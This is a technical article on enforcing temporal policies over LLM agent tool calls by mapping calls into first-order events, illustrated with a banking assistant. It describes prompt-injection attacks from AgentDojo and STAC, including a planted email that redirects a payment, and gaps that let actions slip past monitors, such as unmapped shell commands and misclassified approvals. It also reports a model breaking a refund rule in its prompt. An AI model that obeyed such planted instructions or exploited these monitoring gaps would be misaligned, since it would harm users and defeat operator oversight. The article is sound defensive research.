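# Abstracting language-model agent tool calls into controllable first-order events

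## Tool calls, traces and first-order temporal policies

A language-model agent connects a large language model to software that acts on the model's output, for example by reading a mailbox, querying a database or moving money. The model acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with given arguments. Some functions have effects that cannot be reversed, so developers often place a program between the model and its tools to check each call against a set of rules. Many useful rules concern order and time. For example, a rule may require approval before a refund, or require a customer to authenticate before the agent looks up their orders.

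Computer scientists studied such programs long before language models, under the name of runtime enforcement. They developed logics for writing the rules and proved which rules a program can uphold. Rules in these logics refer to events such as transfer(p, a), read as "amount a goes to payee p", rather than to tool calls, so somebody has to write a function, the abstraction map, that turns an agent's calls, results and messages into events. The proofs cover only what happens after this translation. If the map produces no event for a call that moves money, the money still moves, even though the proofs remain valid.

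A simpler option is to put the rules in the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a simulated retail help desk that allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the rule in its system prompt and still attempted a refund to the customer's PayPal account. Closed frontier models averaged 80.56% conformance with the tool-use policies without a guardrail, and 100% with Agent-C, the paper's external checker.

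### The agent loop

The model itself executes nothing. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model writes a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle:

1. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema for its arguments, written in JSON, a text format for structured data.
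2. The model replies with ordinary text or with one or more tool calls. Each call carries a function name, JSON arguments and an identifier.
3. The application parses the arguments and runs the function.
4. The application returns the output, labelled with the identifier of the call it answers.
5. The model reads the output as part of its context, and either calls another tool or writes its final answer.

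Kamath and colleagues formalise the cycle as transition rules named Infer, Invoke, Execute, Feedback and Terminate. Only Execute changes the state of the tools, so a checker can prevent an effect only if it runs before that rule fires. A checker that runs afterwards can still withhold the output from the model, but this does not undo the effect. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) note this limitation of their own checker, ContrAgent, in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*.

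The schema constrains little beyond the form of a call. In OpenAI's strict mode, the arguments reliably match the schema, so an amount will be a number, but this does not ensure that the customer owes that amount. The application also does not run every tool. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the application usually receives these calls only after they have finished.

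### A banking assistant

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) describes two runs from the banking suite of AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, which plant instructions in text the agent will read. The assistant has the tools `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money(iban, amount, subject)`. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, the transaction history lists the supplier's IBAN (international bank account number), and the assistant pays into that account. In the attacked run, the transaction history is the same, but the inbox contains a planted email with a request to "pay the March difference", and the assistant sends the money to an account that appears only in that email.

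Both runs make the same three calls in the same order. They differ in what came before the final call, and that call alone is not enough to tell them apart.

A fourth tool, `run_command(text)`, extends the example. It passes a string to a shell, so the schema doesn't determine what the call will do. The subject line of a transfer is also free text, but its content matters less.

### Events, signatures and traces

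Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, start from a signature: a finite set of event names, the number of arguments that each name takes, and an infinite domain of data values such as integers or strings. An event is a name together with values for its arguments. The bank needs five names:

- transfer(p, a): amount a goes to payee p.
- approved(p, a): the customer approves a payment of a to p.
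- known_payee(p): p appears as a counterparty in the account's history.
- dispute(t): the customer writes that she contests transaction t.
- freeze(t): the bank puts a hold on transaction t.

Five names give infinitely many possible events, since any string may turn up as a payee.

A trace is a sequence of pairs (τ₀, D₀), (τ₁, D₁), and so on, where the index i is the time-point, τᵢ is its timestamp, and Dᵢ is the finite set of events that occur there. Timestamps never decrease, but they may repeat. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain that events at different time-points are ordered even if they share a timestamp, perhaps because the clock was too coarse to separate them, while events at the same time-point have no order. This distinction matters for an agent as soon as the model puts two calls into a single reply.

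Standard events carry atomic values, but a tool call's arguments may include records that contain lists. *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types* (2023) extends the logic with record, variant and inductive types. Once the user has declared the types, its monitor reads JSON traces directly, which avoids a good deal of encoding, though someone must still decide which calls count as transfers.

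### The operators of MFOTL

Metric first-order temporal logic, MFOTL for short, is a language for conditions on traces. "Metric" refers to its time bounds and "first-order" to its quantifiers over data values. The full grammar is small:

φ ::= ⊤ | e(t₁, …, tₙ) | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ∃x. φ | next φ | previous φ | φ U φ | φ S φ

Here ⊤ is the formula that is always true, e is an event name, and each tₖ is a variable or a constant. The temporal operators each take an interval I of permitted time differences. The formula φ S_I ψ ("since") holds now if ψ held at some time-point within I in the past and φ has held at every time-point after it. The formula φ U_I ψ ("until") is its mirror image in the future. Everything the banking policies need is an abbreviation built from these:

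| Symbol | Reading | True at time-point i when |
|---|---|---|
| □ φ | always | φ holds at i and at every later time-point |
| ♦_I φ | once | φ holds at some j ≤ i with τᵢ − τⱼ in I |
| ♢_I φ | eventually | φ holds at some j ≥ i with τⱼ − τᵢ in I |
| ∀x. φ | for all x | φ holds at i for every data value x |
| φ → ψ | if φ, then ψ | φ fails at i, or ψ holds at i |

The filled diamond, "once", refers to past time-points, and the hollow diamond refers to future ones. An operator without an interval covers the whole past or the whole future. "Once" includes the present time-point if its interval contains zero.

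### Three policies for the bank

**P1:** □ ∀p,a. transfer(p, a) → ♦[0,24h] approved(p, a)

**P2:** □ ∀p,a. transfer(p, a) → ♦ known_payee(p)

**P3:** □ ∀t. dispute(t) → ♢[0,24h] freeze(t)

P1 allows a transfer only if the customer approved that amount to that payee in the preceding 24 hours. P2 allows a transfer only to a payee that has appeared in the account's history at any earlier time. In both policies, the transfer is the guarded event, which the policy permits only if a condition holds. The enabling event, which satisfies that condition, is the approval in P1 and the payee's earlier appearance in P2. P3 instead constrains what happens later, requiring a freeze within 24 hours after a customer disputes a transaction.

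Hublet and colleagues formalise parts of European data-protection law in the same two forms. A system may use a person's data only if that person consented earlier or the controller claimed a legal ground, which resembles P2. It must also delete data within 30 days of a deletion request, which has the same form as P3. They distinguish provisions, which depend on the past and present, from obligations, which depend on the future. P1 and P2 are provisions, and P3 is an obligation, which is harder to guarantee.

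### Evaluating P1 by hand

The following trace is invented because Kekatos and colleagues found no explicit approvals or real timestamps in any of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs they examined. A and B stand for two IBANs.

| Time-point | Hour | Event | Condition in P1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | approved(A, 200) | holds: no transfer here |
| 1 | 10 | transfer(A, 200) | holds: the approval is 10 hours old |
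| 2 | 12 | transfer(B, 200) | fails: no approval for B |
| 3 | 30 | transfer(A, 200) | fails: the approval is 30 hours old |

The "always" at the front of P1 means that the rest of the formula must hold at each of the four time-points. The quantifier ranges over every pair (p, a), and there are infinitely many. Where no event transfer(p, a) occurs, the left side of the implication is false, so the implication is true. No transfer occurs at time-point 0, so every pair satisfies the implication there, and only one pair needs checking at each of the other three.

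At time-point 1 the pair is (A, 200). P1 requires an approved(A, 200) event at the same time-point or earlier, with an age between 0 and 24 hours. The approval at time-point 0 qualifies because its age is 10 − 0 = 10 hours. At time-point 2 the pair is (B, 200), but the only approval in the trace is for A, so the requirement is not met. At time-point 3 the payee and amount match the approval again, but its age is 30 − 0 = 30 hours, which is outside the interval. P1 is therefore false on the trace as a whole.

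If the last transfer happened at hour 20 instead, it would pass. The customer would then have made two payments on one approval, because P1 does not use approvals up. A bank that wants one payment per approval has to specify that, for example by including a payment identifier in both the approval and the transfer events.

MonPoly, the tool that Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu describe, automates this calculation by searching for counterexamples. It takes the negated condition, here

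transfer(p, a) AND NOT ONCE[0,24] approved(p, a)

and reports, at each time-point, the values that satisfy it: (B, 200) at time-point 2 and (A, 200) at time-point 3. The first conjunct is essential. Infinitely many pairs have no approval, so MonPoly rejects the second conjunct on its own as unmonitorable, whereas only finitely many pairs can occur in a transfer. Kekatos and colleagues ran the tool on a hand-written log with a rule of the same form, under which every data export needs consent from the last 24 hours. With consent at hour 0, an export at hour 12 passed and one at hour 48 did not. New consent at hour 50 made an export at hour 60 acceptable again.

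### Why the policies quantify over data

Propositional temporal logic expresses order in the same way but has no variables. Its formulas combine a fixed, finite list of statements, each true or false at a given moment. A bank with two payees and one permitted amount could use it by writing a copy of P1 for each payee. But an agent keeps encountering new payees, files and recipients, and the bank cannot write a copy in advance for an IBAN that first appears in tomorrow's invoice. Dropping the arguments would be worse, because a policy that only requires "some approval came before this transfer" would let the approval for A cover the payment to B.

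In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues let the fields of a tool call range over unbounded values but write each policy as a propositional formula over a finite set of predicates, which ordinary code evaluates at every step. One example policy requires an approval before any refund and caps refunds at $42. If the agent proposes a refund of $50 after approval, the predicate "the amount is at most 42" is false and the checker blocks the call. Predicates can also compare an argument with a value stored earlier in the session, such as the caller's identity. The system can therefore relate data across time, but the relation is in the code and the stored state, outside the temporal formula.

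Kekatos and colleagues concede that a stateful rule engine could implement P2 procedurally. They argue for MFOTL because the policy states the relation explicitly and a reusable engine evaluates it, without new bookkeeping code for each application. That framing seems right. Quantifiers let a reader see what the rule requires from the rule itself, which matters a lot when a bank has to audit it.

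The relation improves the verdicts regardless of how it is implemented. On 25 benign AgentDojo banking runs with GPT-4o, a rule that flags financial actions without approval fired on 11 runs (44.0%), because the runs contained no approvals. The known-payee rule fired on only 6 (24.0%), but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The benign sample is small, but across 700 benign banking runs from many models, the known-payee rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not have added any, since it fires only where the broader rule does.

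A propositional monitor needs a fixed amount of memory, as *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* notes, while a first-order monitor has to store data values whose number may grow with the trace. P1 needs little memory because the monitor can delete an approval after 24 hours. P2 has no time limit, so the monitor must keep a permanent list of known payees. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008) prove in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* that, under certain restrictions, the space stays polynomial in the number of data values seen so far. This should rarely be a problem for one customer's payees.

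### Monitors and enforcers

A monitor reads the trace and reports violations. An enforcer also intervenes, suppressing or causing actions so that the policy holds. On the four-event trace, a monitor for P1 would report two bad transfers, and an enforcer would stop both before the bank executed them. Both can use the same logical test. Xiao and colleagues use one checker online, where it blocks calls, and offline, where it only scores recorded traces. The study by Kekatos and colleagues is entirely offline, so its detection rates measure how often a rule fired on a finished run. They leave open how a live agent would react to a blocked call.

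The two roles differ on P3. Suppose a customer disputes a transaction at hour 5, so the freeze is due by hour 29. A monitor such as MonPoly waits to give its verdict until it has read enough of the trace to decide, so it reports a missed freeze after the deadline, when the money may be gone. An enforcer has to order the freeze itself before hour 29 runs out, even if the agent makes no call in the meantime. The enforcer of Hublet and colleagues can do this because it gets a chance to act before every tick of the clock. Without the 24-hour bound, the enforcer would have no deadline, and no finite stretch of trace could violate the policy, since the freeze might still come. ContrAgent handles unbounded duties by reminding the agent at the end of the session and recording a failure if nothing follows.

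An enforcer's options therefore depend on the event. It can hold back a transfer (a suppressible event) and order a freeze (a causable event), but it can only note a customer's complaint (an only-observable event).

A good enforcer is sound, meaning that every trace it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves traces that already obey the policy unchanged. Both properties concern the trace. Hublet and colleagues ask when compliance of the observed trace carries over to the system itself, and give two conditions from earlier work: the order of events must match the order of actions, and the enforcer must be fast enough to keep up with the system. Their model assumes that the events capture the system's actions. For a language-model agent, whether they do depends on the abstraction map.

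## Turning a tool call into events and predicates

The abstraction map is a function from a session's history to a trace. The history contains every call the model has requested, every result and every message, while the trace contains only what policies can refer to. The map must be deterministic and incremental. A new call may add to the trace, but it should not change the part on which the enforcer has already acted. Whoever writes the map has a lot of freedom within those limits.

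### What the author of the map decides

Some calls need no event. The bank's policies P1, P2 and P3 never mention the inbox, so the map can send `read_inbox` to the empty set. This is harmless here because "once" and "eventually" depend on whether an event occurs within some period, not on the number of steps in between. The number of steps does matter for a policy with "next" or "previous". If the map drops read-only calls, "the next event" skips over them, and the policy may no longer mean what its author intended.

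The map also determines which arguments the event keeps. The event transfer(p, a) keeps the IBAN and the amount of `send_money` but discards the subject line, so no policy can restrict what the agent writes there. Keeping the subject would add only one quantified variable to P1. An author who is unsure whether an argument matters should probably keep it.

Several tools can share one predicate. A bank may offer scheduled payments alongside immediate ones, and if only `send_money` produces transfer events, an agent can get around P1 by scheduling a payment for a minute later. To prevent this, the policy author can list all the tools that move money or define the event by its effect. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use both methods in FORGE, an enforcer whose policies are if-then rules in the database language Datalog. One policy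 restricts access to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drug labels by matching requests to the FDA's server, whatever the tool is called. Another, for a coding agent, depends on a list of tools that edit files or push code, and they note that a different host application would need a new list.

Conversely, one call can yield several events. If a payroll tool takes a list of fifty payees, the natural translation is fifty transfer events at the same time-point, so that P1 applies to each payment. If the enforcer must block one of the fifty, it still has to stop the whole call, unless the tool can run again with a shorter list.

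The map can also record the start and end of a call separately. The enforcer must check a transfer when the agent requests it, but an approval should count only after the result comes back. FORGE has separate facts for calls and results. In the FDA policy, an agent must first register with its supervisor through a tool, and the policy accepts only a result that contains a confirmation, not the request alone.

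Kekatos and colleagues use a coarser map, and one of their examples shows the risk. Chain 395 is from STAC, a benchmark of 483 recorded attacks, each a chain of calls that look harmless until the last one. It has four calls: `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The map drops the two read-only calls and turns `confirm_for_deletion` into approval(395) and `delete` into destructive(395), with the chain number as the only argument. The policy requires an approval before any destructive action in the same chain, so the monitor reports no violation for this attack. It does report one in chain 0, where an export happens without an approval.

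But chain 395 is an attack, like every chain in STAC. The agent called the confirmation tool itself, and the map counted that call as an approval because of the tool's name. The trace included neither the tool's answer nor what the approval was for.

### Records that fill up as the call runs

Agent-C and ContrAgent keep a call and its result together. In Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues define an event as a tuple (P, x, σ, y), where P is the tool, x is its arguments, σ is a selection of facts about the tools' stored state, read just before the call, and y is the output. The checker evaluates the first three parts, appends them to the trace if they comply, and fills in y after the tool has run. Since the output does not exist when the call is checked, the policy language forbids references to it, as well as to the outputs of future calls.

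The retail help desk shows why all four parts are useful. A customer may see an order only after authenticating, and only if the order is theirs. Suppose the model calls `find_user_id_by_email` and the tool returns user 17, which becomes the y of the first event. The model then requests `get_order_details` for order 55. Before the call runs, Agent-C looks up who owns order 55 and puts the answer into σ. The policy compares the y of the earlier event with the σ of the new one, and Agent-C rejects the call unless both are user 17. A policy that checked only tool names would let any authenticated customer read any order.

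ContrAgent (Xiao et al.) maps sequences of interface events to sequences of action records, written π : E* → Σ*. Each agent action gets exactly one position in the output sequence. A tool's result goes into the record of the call it answers, and an incoming message updates a store of context values, so neither adds a position. "Next" therefore always means the agent's next action. If results had their own positions, a rule such as "the next step after a refund is a confirmation email" would always fail, because the refund's result would come next.

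ContrAgent's formulas refer to these records only through a fixed vocabulary of interaction predicates. Each predicate is a deterministic test P(s, a, c), where s is the session state, a is the current action record and c is a parameter such as a text pattern or a limit. Structural predicates test a discrete condition, and numeric predicates compare a quantity with a bound. The table lists some of them, with invented example uses for the bank.

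| Predicate | Family | What it tests or measures | Use at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call(T) | structural | the agent calls tool T | a transfer is under way |
| ArgHas(T, f, p) | structural | argument f of T matches pattern p | the IBAN is Swiss |
| OutHas(T, p) | structural | the result of T matches pattern p | the payment succeeded |
| Match(f, k) | structural | field f equals the stored value k | the payee is the approved one |
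| Subset(f, S) | structural | the values in f lie in the set S | the payee is on a fixed list |
| Cnt(T) | numeric | number of calls to T so far | at most five transfers |
| Num(T, f) | numeric | value of the numeric argument f | at most 1,000 euros |
| Since(a) | numeric | time elapsed since event a | approval under 24 hours old |

Other predicates cover the text of messages, file paths, permissions, data flow between agents, token use and the depth of delegation.

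The vocabulary covers much of P1, but awkwardly. `Match` compares a field with one stored value, so if the customer has approved payments to both A and B, code outside the formula has to track the two approvals and decide which one applies. In MFOTL, the quantifier does this. `Since` reads the wall clock, which lets the software support a 24-hour limit. However, Xiao and colleagues describe `Since` as an extension of the implementation that their formal model leaves out, so the logic for which they state their results does not include that limit.

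### Facts that only the database holds

Some rules depend on facts that are not in the call. For example, the retail refund rule depends on how the customer originally paid, but the model's request contains only the order and the proposed payment method, so someone has to find out the original one.

Agent-C does this with state projections, which are read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. Each takes the stored state and the call's arguments and returns a value. For example, `payment_method_same` checks the proposed payment method against the one on record. Agent-C determines from the policy which projections each tool needs and runs them while it prepares the call. The values are therefore current as long as no other process modifies the tools' state, which Kamath and colleagues state as an assumption. That seems hard to guarantee without a database lock at a company where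 staff and several agents work on the same orders.

Readers also still need to check the condition that the projections produce. For gift cards, the refund condition tests only whether the payment identifier contains the string `gift_card`. The policy requires an existing gift card, and the condition omits that requirement, although Kamath and colleagues call it a faithful translation of the policy. Unless the refund tool checks that the card exists, this condition won't prevent a refund to a nonexistent card.

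FORGE divides the facts available to a policy into three classes:

- Event facts describe what happened, for example ToolCall(a, k) for a call and ToolResult(e, k) for a result.
- Provenance facts describe influence. DependsOn(v, u) means that event v may depend on event u.
- Domain facts describe the surrounding system, such as user roles, approvals and the classification of files.

Palumbo and colleagues store events in a graph instead of a single sequence, since several agents may act at once and the order in a log need not reflect who influenced whom. The graph is deliberately cautious and treats a model's reply as dependent on every message in the history it received. Too many edges can block a harmless action, while a missing edge leaves part of the context out of the policy check. Datalog also treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If the map omits an approval, a rule that requires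 one blocks the action, but if it fails to mark a document as untrusted, a rule that blocks untrusted influence lets the action through.

FORGE can take database facts from earlier tool results. Palumbo and colleagues wrote policies for τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. Their retail policy tracks each order's original payment method from the lookup to the later modification. Their airline policy denies a cancellation unless the agent has already retrieved the reservation, and then applies conditions such as cabin class and time of booking. Using earlier results avoids separate access to the database, but the facts are only as recent as the lookup.

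Xiao and colleagues built a library for the same benchmark that holds the 37 policy rules ContrAgent can decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and omits those that need facts from the environment's database. (Their latency measurements list 43 contracts for τ²-bench, so the two counts apparently use different units.) Because of these omissions, a session can follow all 37 rules and still violate the company's policy document. The omission is more a choice about the library than a limit of the logic, since ContrAgent's context values could in principle carry a fact looked up in the database.

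The designs differ mainly in what one entry of the trace contains:

| Design | One entry | Result of a call | Order of entries | Database facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | tool, arguments, state, output | completes the entry | sequence | read just before the call |
| ContrAgent | one agent action | completes the entry | sequence | rules omitted for τ²-bench |
| FORGE | a call, result or message | separate entry | partial order | earlier results or supplied facts |
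| Kekatos and colleagues, generic policies | risk class and run number | no entry | sequence | none |

None of the four gives the bank everything it needs for P1, which compares data values and measures time in hours. Palumbo and colleagues list metric temporal operators as a possible extension of FORGE. Kekatos and colleagues handle both data values and time in MFOTL, but only on their hand-written logs. They propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including a timestamp and the state before and after. The state-before field would hold much the same information as Agent-C's σ.

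### Guessing the class from the name

Writing a predicate for every tool takes time, and somebody has to repeat the work when the tools change. Kekatos and colleagues instead sort tools into five risk classes: destructive actions, removal of protections, financial commitments, exports of data, and changes to devices or configurations. A tool belongs to a class if its lower-cased name contains one of the strings listed for that class, such as `delete`, `disable`, `transfer`, `upload` or `set_`. A sixth list, which includes `confirm` and `verify`, marks approvals. The same map works on tools its author has never seen.

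Accuracy was measured on 54 tool names labelled by hand without reference to any detection result. The keyword map made 27 correct assignments and 3 wrong ones, and missed 5, giving a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.84. Its main class matched the hand label for 47 of the 54 names (87.0%).

The map found all seven destructive tools but wrongly included two others. It missed two of the nine financial tools and two of the six export tools. Missed tools are the greater concern for an enforcer, because a policy on exports has no effect on an export that produces no event. With classes this small, however, a single tool changes recall by at least ten percentage points.

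A worse case is the bank's `run_command`, the most powerful tool the assistant has. It would produce no event, because its name contains none of the strings on any list. But a tool named `update_wireless_settings` would count as financial, because "wireless" contains `wire`.

Kekatos and colleagues found errors of this kind in their own lists after the first measurements. The string `ack`, meant for tools that acknowledge something, also matched `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack`. The Slack part of AgentDojo contains 595 calls to these two tools, and the map classified every one as an approval, which stopped all later policies in that run from firing. The string `authorize` similarly made the map classify the lookup `list_authorized_personnel` as an approval. After they fixed the approval list, detection of successful attacks in the Slack suite rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

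A separate error in the opposite direction came from the string `transaction`, which matched tools that only retrieve past transactions, so reading an account statement counted as moving money. Excluding names that begin with `get_`, `list_`, `read_` and similar prefixes raised the precision of the typing from 0.84 to 0.90. After both corrections, detection across AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of benign runs with an alarm fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. The mistakes had therefore made the method look worse than it was. But the false approvals would have been dangerous in a live enforcer, because a single call to invite a colleague would have allowed every risky action for the rest of the session.

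They then repeated the evaluation under four versions of the map. The hand-corrected version uses hand labels wherever they exist. The conservative version removes any tool that matches more than one risk class from all of them. The expanded version keeps the keyword classes and adds classes the keywords missed.

| Version of the map | AgentDojo attacks detected | AgentDojo benign runs with an alarm | STAC attacks detected |
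|---|---|---|---|
| conservative | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |
| keywords, as published | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| hand-corrected and expanded (same results) | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |

The hand-corrected map is the most accurate by construction, yet it triggers alarms on about 54 of the 123 benign runs, compared with 36 for the published map. The policies require approvals that AgentDojo never records, so almost every additional tool that the map classifies correctly produces more alarms, on legitimate tasks as well as attacks. The hand-corrected and expanded maps give identical results, which supports this explanation. On these runs, the hand labels changed the outcome by adding classes the keywords had missed. A more accurate map can therefore make a crude policy less usable, and a low alarm rate is weak evidence that a map is correct.

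Predicates that name a specific tool avoid most of this guesswork. Xiao and colleagues tested how much errors in evaluating predicates hurt ContrAgent, using 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, a benchmark of standard operating procedures. When they replaced the most influential predicate, whether the goal action succeeded, with its true value, the share of unsafe runs that ContrAgent caught rose only from 75.1% to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to requirements that no contract covered. The test corrected only one predicate, so it doesn't rule out errors in the others, but it suggests that with handwritten predicates, missing requirements are a larger problem than evaluation errors.

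### Derived predicates in code or in the policy

Many policies need a predicate that no single argument supplies. Suppose the bank wants to relax P1 to require approval only for transfers above 1,000 euros. The map could compare the amount with the threshold in ordinary code and emit an event large_transfer(p, a), which the enforcer would treat like any other event. ContrAgent puts all its tests in code this way.

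Alternatively, the map can emit the plain transfer, and the policy can contain the definition. EnfGuard (2025), an enforcer for MFOTL policies, supports functions and let bindings for this purpose. A let binding gives a formula a name, which the rest of the policy can use as if it were an event:

let large(p, a) = transfer(p, a) ∧ euros(a) > 1000 in

□ ∀p,a. large(p, a) → ♦[0,24h] approved(p, a)

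Here `euros` is a function that converts cents into euros. An auditor can see the threshold in the policy, and the bank can change it without editing the map. The trace also includes transfers under 1,000 euros, which the bank needs to test a lower threshold on last month's sessions.

Moving the definition into the policy doesn't make every part of it more reliable, because the function `euros` is still code and a proof about the enforcer takes its output as given. The bank also doesn't execute a "large transfer" as such, so to prevent one, the enforcer has to trace the predicate back to the underlying transfer and stop that.

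Palumbo and colleagues use both placements for the same idea. In their introductory example, the fact ExternalSend(a) is supplied to the rule. In the policy they tested, the rule itself checks that the tool is `send_email` and applies a function, `recipient_is_external`, to the address. Such functions can process strings, query other data sources or call a classifier. Datalog rules can also be recursive, and FORGE uses recursion to mark an event as tainted if it depends on another tainted event, either directly or through any number of intermediate events.

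Computing tests in code also makes the policies themselves harder to analyse. A propositional solver treats "at most 5 calls" and "more than 7 calls" as unrelated statements that could both be true. ContrAgent checks its library for conflicts before use, so Xiao and colleagues have to add such arithmetic relations back as background conditions.

For the bank, the map can reasonably extract and standardise values, which requires knowledge of the tools. Thresholds and categories can go in the policy, where the people responsible for the rules can read them.

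### The map for send_money

The following definition gives, for each new item in the history, the set of events it adds to the trace:

α(request `send_money(iban, amount, subject)`) = { transfer(norm(iban), cents(amount)) }

α(result of `get_transactions` with rows r₁, …, rₖ) = { known_payee(norm(rⱼ.counterparty)) : 1 ≤ j ≤ k }

α(request `read_inbox()`) = ∅

α(request `run_command(text)`) = { command(text) }

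The function norm removes spaces from an IBAN and capitalizes the letters, and cents turns the amount into a whole number, so 200 and 200.0 count as the same amount. The subject line appears in the ordinary log but not in the event, because none of the three policies restricts it. The transfer event marks the request, because that is the enforcer's last chance to prevent the payment. If the bank later wants a daily limit on money that actually left the account, it can add an event paid(p, a) for each successful result.

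If norm cannot parse an IBAN, the program has to refuse the call before it checks the policy. If the map returned the empty set instead, there would be no transfer event at that time-point, so P1 and P2 would hold there and the malformed request would go through to the tool. The program also has to refuse calls to tools that the map doesn't cover.

The lookup line takes payees only from the rows that `get_transactions` returns, so an IBAN in an email does not become a known payee. The approved and dispute events have no line because they come from the customer's messages, not from tool calls. The freeze event corresponds to an action that the enforcer itself orders.

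The line for `run_command` is a stopgap. None of the three policies mentions command events, so a shell command that moves money would satisfy all of them. Until the bank can decide what a given command does, it could add the policy □ ∀x. ¬command(x), which forbids the tool.

Applied to the two AgentDojo runs, with S for the supplier's account, X for the attacker's and m for the amount, the map yields these traces, leaving out empty sets and any other payees in the history:

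| Run | After the lookup | At the payment request | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| legitimate | known_payee(S) | transfer(S, m) | holds |
| attacked | known_payee(S) | transfer(X, m) | fails |

P1 fails on both runs because neither contains an approval. An enforcer with both policies would therefore also stop the payment to the supplier until the customer approved it.

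## Arguments that name objects: sameness and origin

A policy in MFOTL connects events through equal values. P1 accepts a transfer only if an earlier approval has the same p and the same a, and strings are equal only if they match character by character. But the bank wants to control payments to accounts, and the strings only name them. P1 therefore works as intended only if each account has a single spelling in the trace and each spelling always refers to the same account. A matching string can also come from anyone, since the IBAN in a planted email is as well-formed as the one in the account's history.

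### Two strings for one object

An agent may refer to the same file as `plan.txt`, `./plan.txt` or `/home/anna/plan.txt`, and a symbolic link can add an unrelated name. A web address may redirect to another. Banks print IBANs in groups of four characters, while software often stores them without spaces.

The consequences of a missed match depend on the policy. In P1 and P2, an earlier event permits the transfer, so if the spellings differ, the enforcer blocks a payment it should allow. Suppose the bank also records reports of fraudulent accounts and adds this policy:

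□ ∀p,a. transfer(p, a) → ¬♦ reported_fraud(p)

Here the earlier event forbids the transfer, so a missed match allows the transfer to go through. Treating two different objects as one causes the opposite error in each case. If a map converts file paths to lower case on a system that distinguishes `Plan.txt` from `plan.txt`, approval to delete one file also covers the other. According to the Internet Architecture Board's *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, failures can range from denial of service to elevation of privilege when the parties to a security decision use different algorithms to compare identifiers. For an agent, those parties are the enforcer and the tool.

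Normalisation rewrites each value into a standard spelling before the event enters the trace, as norm does for IBANs. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a more thorough version in IntentFlow, a checker that sits between a model and its tools for email, calendars, files and databases. It unifies Unicode variants of a character, replaces look-alike letters, removes invisible characters and decodes percent-encoded addresses and paths. Their logs still revealed two errors, which they fixed. IntentFlow kept trailing punctuation as part of a web address, and it compared a list of recipients as one long string, which let through a list with an attacker's address appended. A map that emits one event per recipient avoids the list problem.

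Normalisation uses only the text, so it can't determine where a link or redirect leads, or who "my manager" is. For this, IntentFlow uses handwritten lists, including an alias directory with 77 phrases for 15 entries and a registry with 46 names for 11 endpoints. The registry also follows redirects. A stricter check, which Ameur and colleagues modelled on an earlier defence called CaMeL, accepted only values that appeared verbatim in the request. It rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks because the user had named a person or an endpoint by an alias, while IntentFlow completed all 50. But on 20 legitimate tasks adapted from AgentDojo, IntentFlow blocked five because its registry resolved an alias to a different address from the one in the task. Somebody has to maintain these lists, and the enforcer can't distinguish an outdated entry from an attack.

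The tool can avoid the matching problem by issuing stable identifiers. The bank could number its customer's payees and let `send_money` accept only those numbers. Payee 17 then has one spelling, and the model can't pay an account that has no number. But someone still has to connect the customer's words "my landlord" to 17, and the record behind 17 may change.

### One string for different objects

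*PROVISO* (2026), a paper on choosing agent actions by provenance, includes a banking case that shows how a record can change while its identifier stays the same. The user asks for an additional payment after a subscription's price has gone up. Text in the subject field of a transaction introduces a different account, and the agent proposes to update scheduled transaction 6 with that account as the recipient. A guard, TS-Guard, allowed the call. After such an update, the number 6 refers to a payment to somebody else. If the bank's approval event contained only the number, an approval given before the update would still match.

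The approval should therefore include the facts the customer agreed to, as P1 does with the payee and the amount. For a file, the map can add a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes when the file does. An approval to upload `plan.txt` then stops applying once someone edits the file. If the approval doesn't include such facts, the policy needs a time limit short enough that the object is unlikely to change. P2 has no such limit.

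Another option is to look up the object before the check. The enforcer finds the full path of the file, the final address after all redirects, or the current recipient of payment 6, and puts that value in the event. Agent-C's state projections can supply such facts. The enforcer should also pass the value to the tool, because a tool that receives the original string has to look up the object again and may get a different result.

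An object may change between the lookup that describes it and the tool call that acts on it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines cases in which an agent checks something with one tool call and relies on it in a later one. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines browser agents, where a page may change after the agent chooses where to click, giving the click a different effect.

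IntentFlow computes a hash of the approved call and refuses to run the tool if the call has changed since. This keeps the arguments the same, but the objects they refer to can still change. *Mind the Gap* proposes fusing the checking tool and the acting tool into one, which removes the model's processing time between the check and the action. Another process could still intervene between the two steps unless the fused tool locks the data. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), fusing, prompt rewriting and a monitor for risky pairs of calls together achieved a modest reduction in the share of runs with such flaws, from 12% to 8%, on a benchmark of 66 tasks. Where the bank controls the tool, it would do better to check the recipient inside the same database transaction that moves the money.

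### Known payees and known contacts

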